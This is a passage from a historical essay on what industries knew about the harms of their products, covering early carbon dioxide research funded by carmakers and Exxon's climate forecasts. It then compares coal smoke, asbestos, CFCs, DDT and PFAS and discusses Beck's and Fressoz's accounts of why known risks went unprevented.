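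Keeling camped in forests, deserts and mountains and collected air at all hours. Earlier researchers had found that carbon dioxide varied widely from place to place, but Keeling kept measuring about 310 parts per million in the afternoon wherever he went. The air evidently had a steady background level of carbon dioxide, so careful measurements over a long enough time could show whether it was rising. He used government money to take such measurements in Antarctica and on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, and in 1960 he published the first clear evidence of a rise.

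The reporter Rebecca John uncovered the proposal and described it in DeSmog's *New Evidence Reveals Fossil Fuel Industry Sponsored Climate Science in 1954* (2024). She considers the research the earliest known climate research to receive money from the fossil fuel industry. By 1956, eighteen automotive companies, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, had given the Foundation at least $280,000.

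The Foundation's money mattered to Keeling, but there was not much of it. In October 1956 Epstein asked to spend the remaining $9,000 on other equipment, so less than $5,000 had gone on the carbon dioxide study. By its own account, the Air Pollution Foundation spent more than $400,000 on a single survey of Los Angeles air in 1954. The American Institute of Physics history *Money for Keeling* (2024) doubts that Epstein's sentence about climate made any difference to the trustees, since global warming was then an obscure and speculative subject. That is probably right, because they were looking for the source of smog. They also got a useful answer, as their 1956 report attributed about two thirds of the carbon dioxide in the city's air to petroleum products.

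In March 1955 the Foundation printed Epstein's proposal in full in its first progress report and, according to Climate Files, sent copies to all its trustees and contributors. Charles Kettering of General Motors was a trustee, and Ford and the Automobile Manufacturers Association were contributors. The report may be the earliest surviving document sent to American carmakers that connected fossil fuels with climate. The connection appeared in one cautious sentence of a technical report on smog, and nobody knows whether Kettering or anyone at Ford read it.

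### "Innocuous"

Eight months later the Foundation stated in its second progress report that "water and carbon dioxide are considered to be innocuous". Climate Files suspects that the oil industry influenced the report. In April 1955 the Foundation's president, Lauren Hitchcock, wrote a confidential memo about a meeting with oil executives, who complained that he was drawing attention to refineries and running "too broad a program of research". An official of the Western Oil and Gas Association told him that the industry had funded the Foundation on the understanding that it would be "protective".

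The memo casts doubt on the Foundation's later boast that no contributor had ever tried to steer its research away from sensitive subjects. It does not show, however, that the executives objected to the carbon dioxide study, which the Foundation extended in December 1955. When the Foundation's staff called carbon dioxide harmless in November, they probably meant that it does not cause smog, which is true. But the March report had described it as a possible danger to civilization.

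In 1955 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, also began paying for research in the same laboratory. The work included about 2,300 measurements of carbon in tree rings each year. The proposal explained that fossil fuels were increasing the carbon dioxide in the air, but it did not mention climate. The Institute does not appear to have published the results, and it did not answer DeSmog's questions about its part in the Foundation.

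### Warnings to the oil industry

In November 1959 the physicist Edward Teller spoke at a conference in New York that the Institute had helped to organise for the oil industry's 100th anniversary. Teller, best known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, told the guests that carbon dioxide from burning fuel would warm the Earth. He thought that a 10 percent increase in the gas would be enough to melt the ice caps and put New York under water.

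That prediction greatly overstated the scale of the harm. Carbon dioxide has risen by about a third since 1959, and the sea has not submerged New York. But Teller had described the kind of harm and its cause to an audience of oil executives, and had mentioned the ice caps. The executives could have called his figures alarmist, as some scientists would have, but they had been told about the problem.

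A much more careful warning followed in 1965, when a panel of President Johnson's science advisers reported on carbon dioxide and recommended measuring it for decades to come. That November, Frank Ikard described the report to the Institute's members as its president, and told them that burning coal, oil and gas might cause marked changes in climate by 2000. He also passed on a prediction that pollution from car engines would make a cleaner way of powering vehicles a national necessity.

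The Institute then paid the Stanford Research Institute to review what scientists knew about pollutants in the atmosphere. In their 1968 report, Elmer Robinson and Robert Robbins wrote that significant changes in temperature were almost certain by 2000, and that the damage to the environment could be severe. They were unsure how much dust and other particles might cool the Earth, but they regarded carbon dioxide as the most likely cause of serious trouble.

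In the same year, however, two specialists in car engines, Myers and Uyehara (1968), told the Society of Automotive Engineers in *Air Pollution from Automobile Exhaust* that exhaust contained water and carbon dioxide, "both of which are considered harmless". They concentrated on nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and were confident that engineers would solve the problem without turning to electric cars. This was not a fringe opinion, as Myers became the Society's president the following year.

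Myers and Uyehara were writing about what makes city air unpleasant or poisonous, and carbon dioxide does neither. They may also not have known what the oil industry's consultants had just written, since an engineer could work on exhaust for a whole career without meeting a climate scientist. Their paper is good evidence that knowledge of global warming had not yet become part of ordinary car engineering, but much weaker evidence of what a few researchers at the car companies knew.

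### Ford and General Motors

Gilbert Plass joined Ford's Aeronutronic division in California in 1956, the year he published his main papers on carbon dioxide. He worked there until 1963 and continued to write about the subject. Aeronutronic worked on missiles and space equipment, so Ford's car designers in Detroit didn't need to read his papers for their work. But while he was at Ford, its managers could have consulted one of the world's leading experts on global warming within their own company.

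General Motors hired the scientist Ruth Reck in 1965. In the 1970s she published calculations of how dust and gases in the atmosphere affect the Earth's temperature. Decades later, she told journalists that she had discussed the danger of warming with senior people at the company. Her publications show what one General Motors researcher knew, but her account of those conversations is harder to check because she gave it so long afterwards.

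When the journalists asked General Motors about this in 2020, a spokeswoman replied that events one or two generations ago were irrelevant to the company's current strategy, but did not deny that the research had taken place. From 1989 the American carmakers and their trade association belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that fought limits on emissions and cast doubt on the science. Ford left in 1999 and General Motors in 2000.

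### Scoring Exxon's projections

The oil company Exxon left much fuller records than the carmakers. Its scientists began studying carbon dioxide in the late 1970s. One idea was to analyse old wines to see whether the extra gas in the air came from fossil fuels or from cleared forests. The company cut the programme in 1982.

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes tested the forecasts that Exxon's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. They compared each projected rate of warming with what thermometers later showed, and gave it a score:

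skill = 1 − |projected − observed| ÷ observed

For example, a forecast of 0.20°C a decade would score 75 percent if the world actually warmed by 0.16°C a decade. Exxon's forecasts scored 72 percent on average, and 63 to 83 percent of them were consistent with later temperatures. Its typical forecast was about 0.2°C of warming a decade. Some of the best-known government forecasts, which the NASA scientist James Hansen presented in 1988, scored 38 to 66 percent.

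The scores show that Exxon's scientists understood the problem at least as well as anyone else, but they cannot show how certain its managers should have felt in 1982, when none of the forecasts had yet come true. Exxon's critics rely more on what the company did next. For years, it told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. ExxonMobil, as the company is now called, has replied that those who say "Exxon knew" draw the wrong conclusions and misrepresent an honest internal debate.

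### The lawsuits

Dozens of American states, cities and counties have cited this history in lawsuits against oil companies. Most argue that the companies knew what their products would do and misled the public about it, which can break state laws on nuisance and consumer protection. California made this argument in 2023 when it sued five oil companies and the American Petroleum Institute.

The companies reply that they cannot have hidden the dangers of climate change, because those dangers have been public knowledge for decades. They have a point, since even a small-town newspaper in New Zealand printed the basic idea in 1912. But people can still mislead the public about something already in print, especially if they have better information than the public and deny it.

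So far the courts have mostly considered whether state law can deal with worldwide emissions at all. Hawaii's highest court allowed a suit by Honolulu to go ahead in 2023, while judges in Maryland, New Jersey and South Carolina dismissed similar cases in 2024 and 2025. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal by the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor in a suit brought by Boulder, Colorado. The companies want the justices to rule that federal law blocks such claims. If they win, many of the suits could end without a trial about what anyone knew.

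Carmakers have faced far fewer of these lawsuits. In 2006 California sued six of them, including General Motors and Ford, arguing that the carbon dioxide from their cars was a public nuisance. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, ruling that Congress and the president should decide how to deal with global warming. Epstein's warning to the Air Pollution Foundation went unnoticed in the archives until 2024, so the state's lawyers could not have cited it.

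## Which other technologies were built with their harms known, and which were not?

British factory inspectors reported in 1898, when the asbestos industry was still small, that asbestos dust injured workers. CFC refrigerants, by contrast, had been on sale for more than forty years before anyone worked out what they do to the ozone layer. Joel Mokyr treats the dangers of asbestos, CFCs and leaded gasoline in much the same way, as late discoveries, but he is right only about CFCs.

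It is also worth asking who knew what, and when, about steam power, asbestos, the insecticide DDT, CFCs and the persistent chemicals known as PFAS. These five cases differ in ways that should affect the answer. Anyone could see coal smoke, but asbestos killed slowly and mostly indoors. DDT harmed fish and birds, CFCs damaged the ozone layer 25 kilometres up, and much of the early evidence about PFAS was in company files.

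### Steam engines and coal smoke

Londoners complained about coal smoke before anyone had a steam engine. *Smoke*, an article in the 1860 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica, quotes a motion from the reign of Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. The motion was for a law to stop brewers, dyers and smiths from burning coal, at least while Parliament was sitting, because the smoke was "very prejudicial to the health". The article's writer thought it fortunate that Londoners had since "got over their prejudices".

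James Watt's improved steam engines came into use in 1776. DATAMP's *All Patents of Type*, an index of old patents, dates his patent for improved furnaces to 14 June 1785. Fresh coal gives off gases as it heats, and some of their carbon turns to soot if they meet too little air or a cold surface. Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* explains that Watt closed every route to the chimney except the gaps between the burning coals, so that smoke from the fresh coal had to pass through the fire. He also kept a second, clear fire near the flue to burn whatever escaped the first.

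A French engineer named Dalesme had already shown a smoke-burning device at a fair in 1685. Partington wrote in the 1820s that some people thought the smoke and "noxious effluvia" of steam engines fully cancelled out the engines' advantages. He agreed that the smoke was a serious evil in large manufacturing towns.

Watt therefore knew what kind of harm it was and a good deal about how it arose, and he was selling a remedy for it. His main motive may have been to save coal. According to Britannica, a pound of carbon gives 14,500 units of heat if it burns completely, but only 4,400 if it burns only to carbon monoxide.

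But a smokeless furnace could also waste fuel, as Scientific American's *The Consumption of Smoke* pointed out in 1869, because any air the fire does not need carries heat up the chimney. Britannica put the air needed to burn a pound of coal at about 12 pounds in theory, and up to twice that or more in practice. Suppose the gases leave the boiler at 600°F and the outside air is at 60°F. A pound of air takes 0.24 units of heat to warm by one degree, so an extra 12 pounds of air would carry away

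12 × 0.24 × 540 ≈ 1,560 units

or about 11 percent of the heat in a pound of carbon. A mill owner who doubled his air supply to get rid of smoke would save money only if the smoke had been wasting more than that.

Parliament also regulated smoke from locomotives. Section 114 of the *Railways Clauses Consolidation Act 1845* required every coal-burning locomotive to be of a type that consumed its own smoke, with a £5 fine for each day a railway used one that was not. A properly built engine could still smoke if its crew tended the fire badly, so the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868* made it an offence to let one smoke through carelessness. The *Locomotive Act 1861* had already extended the duty to consume smoke to road vehicles driven by steam "or any other than Animal Power". That wording would have covered a gasoline car, 25 years before Benz applied for his patent.

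The smoke continued, and *Britannica* blamed irregular firing and untrained stokers, saying that the difficulties "do not arise from our ignorance" of fuel or combustion. The amended text of the *Railways Clauses Consolidation Act 1845* shows that section 114 lasted until the Clean Air Act of 1956, which Parliament passed after a few days of smog killed at least 4,000 Londoners in December 1952. Nobody in Watt's time had figures like that, but he and his customers would hardly have been surprised to hear that coal smoke was bad for people.

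### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn and can be spun into yarn. German firms began using it in the 1870s, according to *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany*, and large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879. Within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products.

In the factory inspectors' report for 1898, Adelaide Anderson, who led Britain's women inspectors, named asbestos work as one of four dusty trades with an "easily demonstrated danger to the health of workers". At one factory she and her colleague Lucy Deane found people sifting and carding the fibre by hand, with no ventilation. Deane wrote that the government's medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. She added that the effects had proved injurious, "as might have been expected", where the dust hung in the air in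 any quantity.

The following year, a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient who had worked in an asbestos factory for fourteen years. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people who had been working in his room when he started, and that the others had died at around thirty. If about one young man in 200 died each year, the chance of all nine others dying in those fourteen years was less than one in ten billion. Either the patient was mistaken or the room was deadly, and a visit to the factory could have shown which. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but nobody checked the man's story. That year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among asbestos textile workers.

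Historians disagree about how significant these reports were. In *Asbestos*, a chapter of a European study of early warnings, Gee and Greenberg regard them as competent observations that officials ignored. They add that by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, thinks their account depends on hindsight because it collects remarks that were scattered through very long documents. Anderson's next comment on asbestos took up less than six lines of a 536-page report. An 891-page book on dangerous trades mentioned asbestos once. Another official inquiry in 1917 found no further evidence against it.

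Bartrip argues persuasively that the warnings got little attention, and he gives good reasons why. The British asbestos industry had fewer than 4,000 workers in 1921. The disease took years to develop and looked like tuberculosis, and people who fell ill left the factories, so inspectors no longer saw them. But his evidence also shows that people who didn't mention the danger may still have known about it. Edgar Collis, a medical inspector, left asbestos out of his 1915 lectures on dust diseases, although he had obviously heard of the danger, since he had commented on asbestos in his 1910 report.

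The scale of the harm became clearer after Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room at Turner Brothers in Rochdale, died in 1924 with asbestos in her lungs. Edward Merewether examined 363 workers for the Factory Department's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1930). About a quarter had asbestosis, lung scarring caused by the dust. The rate was 66 percent among those with twenty years in the trade and zero among those with less than four. He examined only people still at work, so the true rates were probably higher.

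Turner Brothers and other manufacturers helped the inspectors work out the asbestos dust regulations of 1931, which came into force the following March. They objected to some details, such as keeping records of ventilation tests, but Bartrip finds no sign that they opposed controlling the dust. Turner Brothers behaved worse over cancer. In 1953 the company asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its Rochdale workers. He found that those with at least twenty years' exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer, and the directors tried to stop him publishing the result.

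Anderson and Deane could not have known about the cancers. Doctors first reported lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s, and the link with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, became clear only in 1960. Mesothelioma appears on average about forty years after the first exposure, and a few months of exposure may be enough to cause it. Gee and Greenberg describe a problem they call the "latency lacuna". By the time a slow disease appears, the factory has changed, so its owners can blame the deaths on old conditions, and nobody can yet prove them wrong. European imports of asbestos peaked in the mid-1970s, well after doctors had published the evidence on both cancers.

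### CFCs and the ozone layer

Most early refrigerators used gases that could poison people or catch fire, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. In his radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime*, Kettering recalled the specification for a replacement, which must not burn, poison or irritate, and should not cost much. Thomas Midgley, who had recently worked on leaded gasoline, took on the job with Albert Henne. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane, a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine later sold as Freon 12.

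This time the company had the gas tested for safety before selling it. The US Bureau of Mines studied it at Midgley's suggestion, and Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) reported in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane* that the makers had selected it because of those results and tests in another laboratory. Two of the scientists who advised on the work, Robert Kehoe and Emery Hayhurst, had defended leaded gasoline. Underwriters' Laboratories, a safety-testing organisation, exposed groups of twelve guinea pigs to refrigerant gases for up to two hours and watched the survivors for several days. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated the gas to the American Chemical Society by breathing it in and blowing out a candle with it. A joint company of General Motors and DuPont began production that December, according to Salem Press.

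Tests correctly showed that chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerants posed little risk of fire or poisoning. The chemical stability that made them safe in a kitchen also allowed them to damage the ozone layer.

Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, explains that gases usually leave the lower atmosphere in one of three ways. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out those that dissolve easily, and oxidation attacks almost any carbon compound that contains hydrogen. CFCs are colourless, hardly dissolve, and contain no hydrogen. They last for decades, until they drift above most of the ozone layer and meet ultraviolet light of very short wavelength, which knocks off a chlorine atom:

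CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The chlorine then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. By Rowland's estimate, one atom destroys about 100,000 molecules of ozone before something removes it. A refrigerator with 150 grams of Freon 12 contains about 2.5 moles of chlorine atoms (a mole is a fixed, very large number of particles). If all of it reached the upper atmosphere, it could destroy

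2.5 × 100,000 × 48 g ≈ 12 tonnes of ozone

where 48 grams is the weight of a mole of ozone.

Experiments on guinea pigs could not have revealed that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Measuring the air in 1930 would not have helped either, because it did not yet contain them. Even when James Lovelock found CFCs over the Atlantic in 1971, one of the most common made up only about 70 parts per trillion of northern air, and he needed a detector he had invented in the 1950s to find it. In 1930, the year Freon went into production, Sydney Chapman published the first good explanation of how the ozone layer forms. Chemists were soon studying in the laboratory how chlorine breaks down ozone, but predicting the damage also required knowing how long CFCs last, what light reaches them at 30 kilometres, and how fast chlorine reacts with everything else at that height.

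Lovelock had the best measurements of CFCs in the world, yet in 1973 he wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard" (Lawrence Hall of Science, *A Mystery Solved*). His mistake is better evidence that the danger was hard to see than any lack of warnings in General Motors' files would be.

That year Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, neither of whom had much experience of atmospheric chemistry, began studying where such long-lived molecules ended up. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already described the chlorine reactions while thinking about volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. In 1974 Molina and Rowland connected those reactions with CFCs in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, and calculated that the gases might last 40 to 150 years and reach 10 to 30 times their existing concentration.

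Balloon samples in 1975 matched Rowland and Molina's calculations of how CFCs thin out with height, but the two chemists did not foresee the worst of the damage. In 1985 British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen from more than 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Rowland called this the greatest surprise of the story.

DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, responded to the 1974 paper by promising to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Kehoe had said much the same about lead in 1925. According to Invention & Technology, the United States ended the use of CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978, and 24 nations signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls CFCs, in 1987. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

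### DDT

The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects, and in the winter of 1943–44 the Allied armies used it to stop a typhus epidemic in Naples. DDT saved many lives and seemed harmless to the people soldiers dusted with it. Civilians in the United States could buy it freely from the end of August 1945.

Government scientists already had doubts about DDT. In 1944 pharmacologists at the US Food and Drug Administration concluded from animal experiments that the safe level for long-term exposure would be very low. A year later they reported in the journal *Science* that DDT builds up in the fat of dogs and passes into their milk. The Fish and Wildlife Service was meanwhile testing DDT on wildlife at its research refuge in Maryland. In July 1945 Rachel Carson, a biologist who edited the Service's publications, offered *Reader's Digest* an article about the tests,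 which the magazine rejected. She had wanted to explain how spraying might affect useful insects and the birds that eat them, and whether it might upset the balance of nature.

Two of her colleagues, Clarence Cottam and Elmer Higgins, published the Service's advice in 1946. They recommended using less than two pounds of DDT an acre in forests to protect birds and mammals, and no more than a fifth of a pound to protect fish. They wanted to limit the dose of DDT, not ban it.

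The biologists knew that heavy spraying killed fish and birds, and the pharmacologists knew that the chemical accumulated in fat. Someone who put these facts together might have guessed that hawks and eagles, which eat many contaminated animals, would fare worst. But nobody in 1945 predicted how DDT would harm them. In 1967 the British ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe compared eggs in old collections and found that peregrine falcon eggshells had abruptly become thinner in the late 1940s. A breakdown product of DDT had thinned the shells, which cracked under the parent birds.

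American farmers, foresters and householders used about 80 million pounds of DDT in 1959, the peak year. When Carson wrote about DDT again in her 1962 book *Silent Spring*, Monsanto, which made the pesticide, published a parody about a country without pesticides where insects ate everything. Monsanto had a fair point about the benefits, but the parody did little to answer the evidence about birds. The United States banned nearly all uses of DDT in 1972.

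### PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of chemicals with very strong bonds between carbon and fluorine. They repel both oil and water and hardly break down. DuPont used one of them, PFOA (also called C8), to make Teflon, and 3M used related chemicals in Scotchgard, a fabric treatment. Companies have sold products made with PFAS since the 1940s.

There are unusually good records of what the two firms knew, because the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained their files when he sued DuPont over contaminated water. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares all 39 documents in one archive of these files, dating from 1961 to 2006, with the published research.

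The earliest is a 1961 report by Dorothy Hood, DuPont's chief of toxicology. She found that chemicals used in making Teflon enlarged rats' livers at low doses, and advised handling them "with extreme care". By Gaber and colleagues' dates, this was about two years before Teflon pans went on sale in America. A 1970 memo summarised tests at DuPont's own laboratory that found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled" and moderately toxic by another route. The article gives that route as "ingested" in one place and "injected" in another, a difference that matters for judging the risk from drinking water.

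In 1979 the laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of 450 milligrams of a closely related salt, and both died within two days. Researchers at 3M had by then found PFAS in fish, according to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, a medical review. A survey of DuPont workers in about 1980 covered eight pregnancies, and two of the babies had defects of the eyes or face. If 3 percent of babies normally have a serious birth defect, the chance of two or more in eight is

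1 − 0.97⁸ − 8 × 0.03 × 0.97⁷ ≈ 0.02

Eight births are too few to prove anything, but the result was odd enough to need explaining, especially because an experiment on pregnant rats had also produced eye changes. DuPont moved women away from C8 in 1981. It told employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at DuPont, and a communication it shared with 3M compared the chemical's toxicity to that of table salt.

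The comparison was misleading because the body gets rid of salt quickly. In 1994 a DuPont report put the half-life of C8 in human blood, the time for half of it to disappear, at 1.5 to 3 years. With a steady intake, a chemical accumulates until the body holds

daily intake × half-life in days ÷ 0.693

For C8 that is between 800 and 1,600 days' worth. A tiny amount in drinking water could therefore build up for years.

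Gaber and colleagues say the companies knew about the toxicity forty years before the public health community. They are comparing a 1970 memo about animals with findings about human disease from 2011. Independent and company scientists were publishing animal studies that showed liver damage in the 1980s, so if only animal evidence is compared, the companies were about twenty years ahead. In 1980 3M's medical director also reported publicly that workers had fluorine compounds in their blood, though he concluded that this did them no harm. The collection of documents is small and came from litigation, so it probably contains a higher share of damaging papers than a random sample would. Even so, the documents are the companies' own, and DuPont had a legal duty to report some of what was in them.

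The US Environmental Protection Agency accused DuPont of failing in that duty, and in 2005 the company agreed to pay $10.25 million and fund some environmental projects. The total cost was less than 2 percent of a year's revenue from products made with C8. An independent panel, set up under another settlement, later linked the chemical to kidney cancer, testicular cancer and other diseases. In 2016 a federal jury in Ohio found that DuPont had acted with malice towards a man who drank contaminated water and developed testicular cancer. The following year the company and its spin-off Chemours settled about 3,500 such claims for $670.7 million.

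### Comparing the five

| Technology | First known warning | Who gave it | General use | Gap | Makers' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | By 1603, about coal fires | Londoners petitioning for a law | Factories from the 1780s | Warning at least 180 years earlier | Watt patented a smoke-burning furnace |
| Asbestos | 1898 | Anderson and Deane, factory inspectors | Mining from 1879, peak use in the 1970s | 19 years after the start, about 75 before the peak | Accepted dust rules in 1931, resisted the cancer findings |
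| CFCs | 1974 | Molina and Rowland | Production from December 1930 | Warning 43 years later | DuPont promised to stop if shown evidence, and agreed to in 1988 |
| DDT | 1944 | Food and Drug Administration pharmacologists | Open sale from August 1945 | Warning about a year earlier | Stressed the benefits and mocked Carson |
| PFAS | 1961, unpublished | Hood, DuPont's toxicologist | Commercial use from the 1940s | Warning 12 to 21 years later | Kept results private and reassured workers |

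The gaps are less exact than they look. The inspectors warned about asbestos half a century before the building boom that followed the Second World War, but after the first mines opened, so whether they were early or late depends on which event marks the start of the age of asbestos. The dates of the warnings can also change. Historians and lawyers have searched hard for early evidence about asbestos and PFAS, and further searching tends to turn up earlier warnings.

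In four of the five cases, somebody had recorded a harm before general use or within about twenty years of its start. Five cases are a poor basis for a general rule. Even if they had been drawn at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent, and they are far from random because these technologies are famous for the harm they did. The table leaves out inventions that alarmed people and then proved harmless, so it cannot be used to estimate how often an early warning is right. Estimating that would require systematic studies of warnings, including false alarms.

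Even these few cases show that people sometimes foresee such harms and sometimes don't. Some people foresaw the harms of asbestos and DDT, but nobody foresaw those of CFCs.

It may be better to count harms than technologies. Factory inspectors saw that asbestos scarred lungs decades before anyone connected it with cancer, and biologists knew that DDT killed fish more than twenty years before Ratcliffe measured eggshells. In both cases, people first noticed the harm that was quick or close at hand. Similarly, they noticed the smell of car exhaust in the 1890s but its carbon dioxide only in the 1950s.

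## Why did knowledge of a harm so often fail to prevent it?

By 1925 the companies selling leaded gasoline knew that lead was a poison, but American drivers could still buy the fuel in 1995. Carmakers conceded in 1954 that cars were the largest source of one ingredient of Los Angeles smog, and California's exhaust controls didn't begin until 1966.

One explanation is that few people paid attention to such dangers until recently. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck made this idea famous in *Risk Society*. Its first chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (Beck, 1986), says that the harmful side effects of industry were nothing new but had "remained unnoticed for a long time" while people struggled to escape poverty. He thought West Germans had begun to worry more about such risks by the early 1970s at the latest. In his view, people could smell or see the older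 dangers, but they need instruments to detect radioactivity or pesticide in milk. Older dangers were also local enough to insure against, but no private insurer would cover a nuclear plant. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens likewise held that modern societies had become "reflexive", meaning they had begun to question their own progress.

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz thinks this account gets the past wrong. *Modernity and the Climate Crisis* (Fressoz, 2024), an excerpt from his book *Happy Apocalypse* (published in French in 2012 and in English in 2024), argues that people in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries thought hard about what industry would do to their surroundings, and went ahead anyway. An earlier article, *Beck Back in the Nineteenth Century* (Fressoz, 2007), gives many examples. In April 1821 France's interior minister asked every prefect, the state's chief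 official in each department, to investigate whether felling forests was cooling the weather and causing floods. Two years later Parisians protested against a gasholder ten times the size of London's largest. They argued that nobody could calculate the chance of an explosion and that insurers would cover neither the gasholder nor the houses near it, the kind of uninsurable risk Beck had thought was new.

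Eugène Huzar, a lawyer who had studied medicine, predicted in 1857 that within one or two centuries railways, steamboats and factories would emit "billions of tons of carbon dioxide", which might "trouble a little the world's harmony". This was 29 years before Benz's patent. Huzar made no calculation, but he expected coal use to keep growing, whereas Arrhenius in 1896 assumed a steady rate. Huzar did not explain what the gas would do, and he also feared that digging up coal would tilt the Earth's axis. Magazines reviewed his books widely, but readers could not have told which of his fears to take seriously.

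Fressoz has applied the argument with two other historians, to climate in *The Fragile Climate of Modernity* (Fressoz and Locher, 2014) and to the whole industrial age in *The Shock of the Anthropocene*, written with Christophe Bonneuil. In an interview, *De-intellectualising Criticism is Fundamental to Moving Forward* (2025), he accepts that the old climate debate was about forests and rainfall, not carbon. The French officials of 1821 were therefore worried about the climate without foreseeing global warming.

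### Disinhibition and the soda works of Rouen

Fressoz uses the word "disinhibition" for whatever lets people go ahead with something they know may be dangerous. They first consider the danger, then find a way to treat it as normal. A permit, a safety standard, an expert report or a payment to the neighbours can each help them do this, even if it also does some good.

His best-documented case is artificial soda, which soap and glass makers needed. Manufacturers made it by treating salt with sulphuric acid, which gives off hydrochloric acid as a gas:

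2 NaCl + H₂SO₄ → Na₂SO₄ + 2 HCl

They then turned the sodium sulphate into soda. Fressoz (2013), in *Payer pour polluer*, says that every two tonnes of soda produced a tonne of acid vapour. The equation implies about 1.4 tonnes of acid for two tonnes of pure soda, but the soda was impure, so his figure is reasonable.

The first soda works in Rouen opened in 1809, in the Saint-Sever district. The fumes burned the vegetation, and workers had to leave the buildings because they could not breathe. The prefect received hundreds of complaints. Everyone involved knew where the fumes came from and what they did. They also knew a remedy, which was to work in closed vessels and condense the fumes, but this was slow and produced only small amounts of soda.

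In January 1810 the prefect moved the works to a heath outside the city, where a state forest began 100 metres from the furnaces. The forest's conservator asked for condensers. The prefect refused, because soda was profitable only if manufacturers made it fast and in bulk. Instead, he had the four manufacturers pay for each hectare of trees they killed and compensate farmers in a nearby village the same way.

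A national decree later that year followed the same reasoning. Before the Revolution, city police could close a workshop that fouled the air. Jean-Antoine Chaptal, a chemist and factory owner who was Napoleon's interior minister until 1804, had complained that this let an ordinary police magistrate decide whether a manufacturer prospered or was ruined. Under the decree, officials examined a factory before it opened and then guaranteed its future. Neighbours could still sue for damages, but they could no longer expect the authorities to remove the factory.

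Experts also contributed to this failure. *Aux risques du passé* (Barthe, 2012) highlights Fressoz's account of the hygienists, the public health specialists of the time, who came to blame workers' illnesses on poverty instead of bad air. On this view, industry would eventually make people healthier because it brought prosperity. *Fressoz Jean-Baptiste, L’apocalypse joyeuse* (Beaurain, 2012) summarises the book's last chapter, which argues that manufacturers and insurers themselves promoted France's late nineteenth-century accident law. The law replaced lawsuits over an employer's fault with compulsory insurance, and people came to see most accidents as an unavoidable part of the job.

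### What the reviewers say

Barthe, a sociologist, accepts that people in the past argued about risk, but is not fully convinced by the rest of Fressoz's argument. He finds Fressoz vague about who did the disinhibiting, and unfair to sociologists, who have studied expert committees and regulations for years. He adds that people now challenge everything about a new technology, including the experts. He concludes that modern societies may already have been reflexive, but have become more so. Fressoz replied that he had named the people and bodies responsible, including Chaptal, and that all this reflection had not stopped carbon emissions from rising. Neither man is neutral, since Barthe co-wrote one of the books that Fressoz was attacking.

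Other reviewers have milder complaints. Beaurain would have liked a final chapter that engaged with the sociologists' concepts. In *Happy Apocalypse*, a review in *Technology and Culture*, Evens (2025) praises the book's archival depth but criticises its broader claims and its narrow focus on mostly France and Britain.

Barthe is probably right that criticism has grown, if only because there are many more scientists, instruments and campaigners. The history of the car partly supports Beck, because people noticed the smell of exhaust long before they learned about the gases they could not perceive. But Hamilton and Henderson were warning about invisible carbon monoxide and lead in the 1920s, half a century before Beck's turning point. Fressoz goes too far in the other direction when he writes in his reply to Barthe that the "moderns" destroyed their environment in full knowledge of what they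 were doing. That was true of the soda makers of Rouen but not of the chemists who developed CFCs.

Disinhibition is also a broad term. It covers several separate obstacles to preventing a known harm, and more knowledge would have removed only some of them.

### Small amounts from many people

Suppose, with invented figures, that a device costs a driver $50 and prevents $200 of harm, spread evenly over a city of 5 million people. The device is well worth having. But the driver's own share of the benefit is

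$200 ÷ 5,000,000 = $0.00004

or four thousandths of a cent. A driver who cares only about his own lungs will not buy it, and he will be right about his own interest even if he knows every detail of how smog forms. If all the drivers fit the device, each of them gains.

Regulators can make a similar mistake by judging pollutants one at a time. Beck pointed out that a trace of poison may be insignificant in any single product and still matter to a person who eats, drinks and breathes traces from hundreds of them. He also described a "general complicity" in which everyone was partly responsible and nobody felt obliged to act. For example, farmers who overused fertiliser could blame European farm policy, and the authorities who licensed the chemicals did not farm the land themselves.

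More knowledge would have done little to change what drivers bought. It mattered more to people who could make rules for all drivers, which is why Kenneth Hahn asked the president for a law after writing to carmakers for twelve years.

### Faith in dilution

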